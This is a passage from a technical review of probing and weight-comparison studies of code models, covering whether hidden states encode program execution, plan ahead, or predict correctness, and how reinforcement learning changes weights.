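The probes did best with the real meanings, which suggests that the model represented something about what the program does, though it is less clear how much. In the version with all commands reassigned, four of the five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, which makes the robot's state harder to track regardless of what the model represents. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but a probe can easily convert a real path into its mirror image, so we would expect the probes to do only slightly worse even if the model represents the real path well.

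The evidence that the model plans ahead is weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's state two commands later with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% from assuming that the state would not change.

The experiment suggests that next-token prediction can teach a model some of what happens when a program runs. Finding such knowledge in a model that has also trained on rewards therefore doesn't show that it came from the rewards. Testing that requires running the same probe on the base model.

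*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, points out another problem with probes in general, which is that they can recover information the model's later layers can't use. Jin and Rinard's experiment can't rule this out, because they changed the meanings of the commands without editing the model's hidden states. To show that a model uses a state, researchers have to alter that state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Jin and Rinard recount that Li and colleagues did this with a model trained on records of Othello games. When they edited the board position in the model's hidden states, its next moves fitted the edited board.

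### Probes for correctness

More recent studies probe ordinary code models for whether a program will work. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a linear probe to Qwen3-4B-Instruct at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe could partly predict whether the program would pass its tests, and adjusting for prompt length made little difference. Because no program existed yet, the probe may have detected how hard the problem was for the model. An estimate of difficulty is useful, but it can't show which of two programs for the same problem is better.

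A correctness probe can target either whether a program is correct or whether the model's own answer about the program's correctness is right, and *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) separates the two. A model's hidden states might contain a signal that a program fails even when the model labels the program correct.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) retrained its probes on randomly permuted labels as a control. This control can detect a probe that fits any labels, but not one that works out the right answer itself from the model's record of the text. Jin and Rinard tried to exclude that possibility.

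Jiang and colleagues used probes to predict each variable's runtime value from a model's hidden states at that variable. They compared the base model, a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and the CodeRL+ model. The error was lowest for CodeRL+ in every layer, with the clearest advantage in the middle layers. This fits the model's training, which rewarded it for predicting variables' values, but does not show that a reward for passing tests has the same effect.

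### Which weights change

Another approach is to compare the weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights, even when training can update all of them. This is consistent with the experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, where training about 3 million additional weights was enough.

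Rounding may be part of the explanation. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format in which the possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Suppose training moves a weight by 0.000001 per step, a typical size in reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the weight has moved by 0.001, or about eight of these intervals. If the directions are random, it typically moves by about 0.00003, less than half an interval, so the stored value stays the same. A weight can look untouched because the rewards did not push it consistently in one direction.

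The share of changed weights also depends on the training method. Khalid and colleagues used LoRA, which trains two small matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. This can change nearly every entry of the large matrix, even though only a few numbers are trained. A count of changed weights would therefore be a poor measure of how much such a model had learned.

A small change to a model's weights could have a superficial or a substantial effect. It could make the model end its answer in the right place, prefer residual networks, or compare designs more accurately. To find out what the changed weights do, researchers could restore them to their old values one group at a time and test which abilities disappear. They could also train a second copy of the model on shuffled scores, since weights that change in both copies probably reflect the training procedure more than the results.

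No one seems to have published a probing or intervention study of a model trained on the measured accuracy of its own networks. A useful study would probe the base model, the trained model and a copy trained on shuffled scores for the accuracy of networks that none of them had written. It would have to check that the probe detects more than obvious features such as the number of layers. Researchers could then alter the hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with high accuracy and see whether the model writes better networks. The same method could test whether the model that Shrestha and colleagues trained associates Resize(256) with high accuracy. So far, the only evidence for that claim is the code the model wrote.
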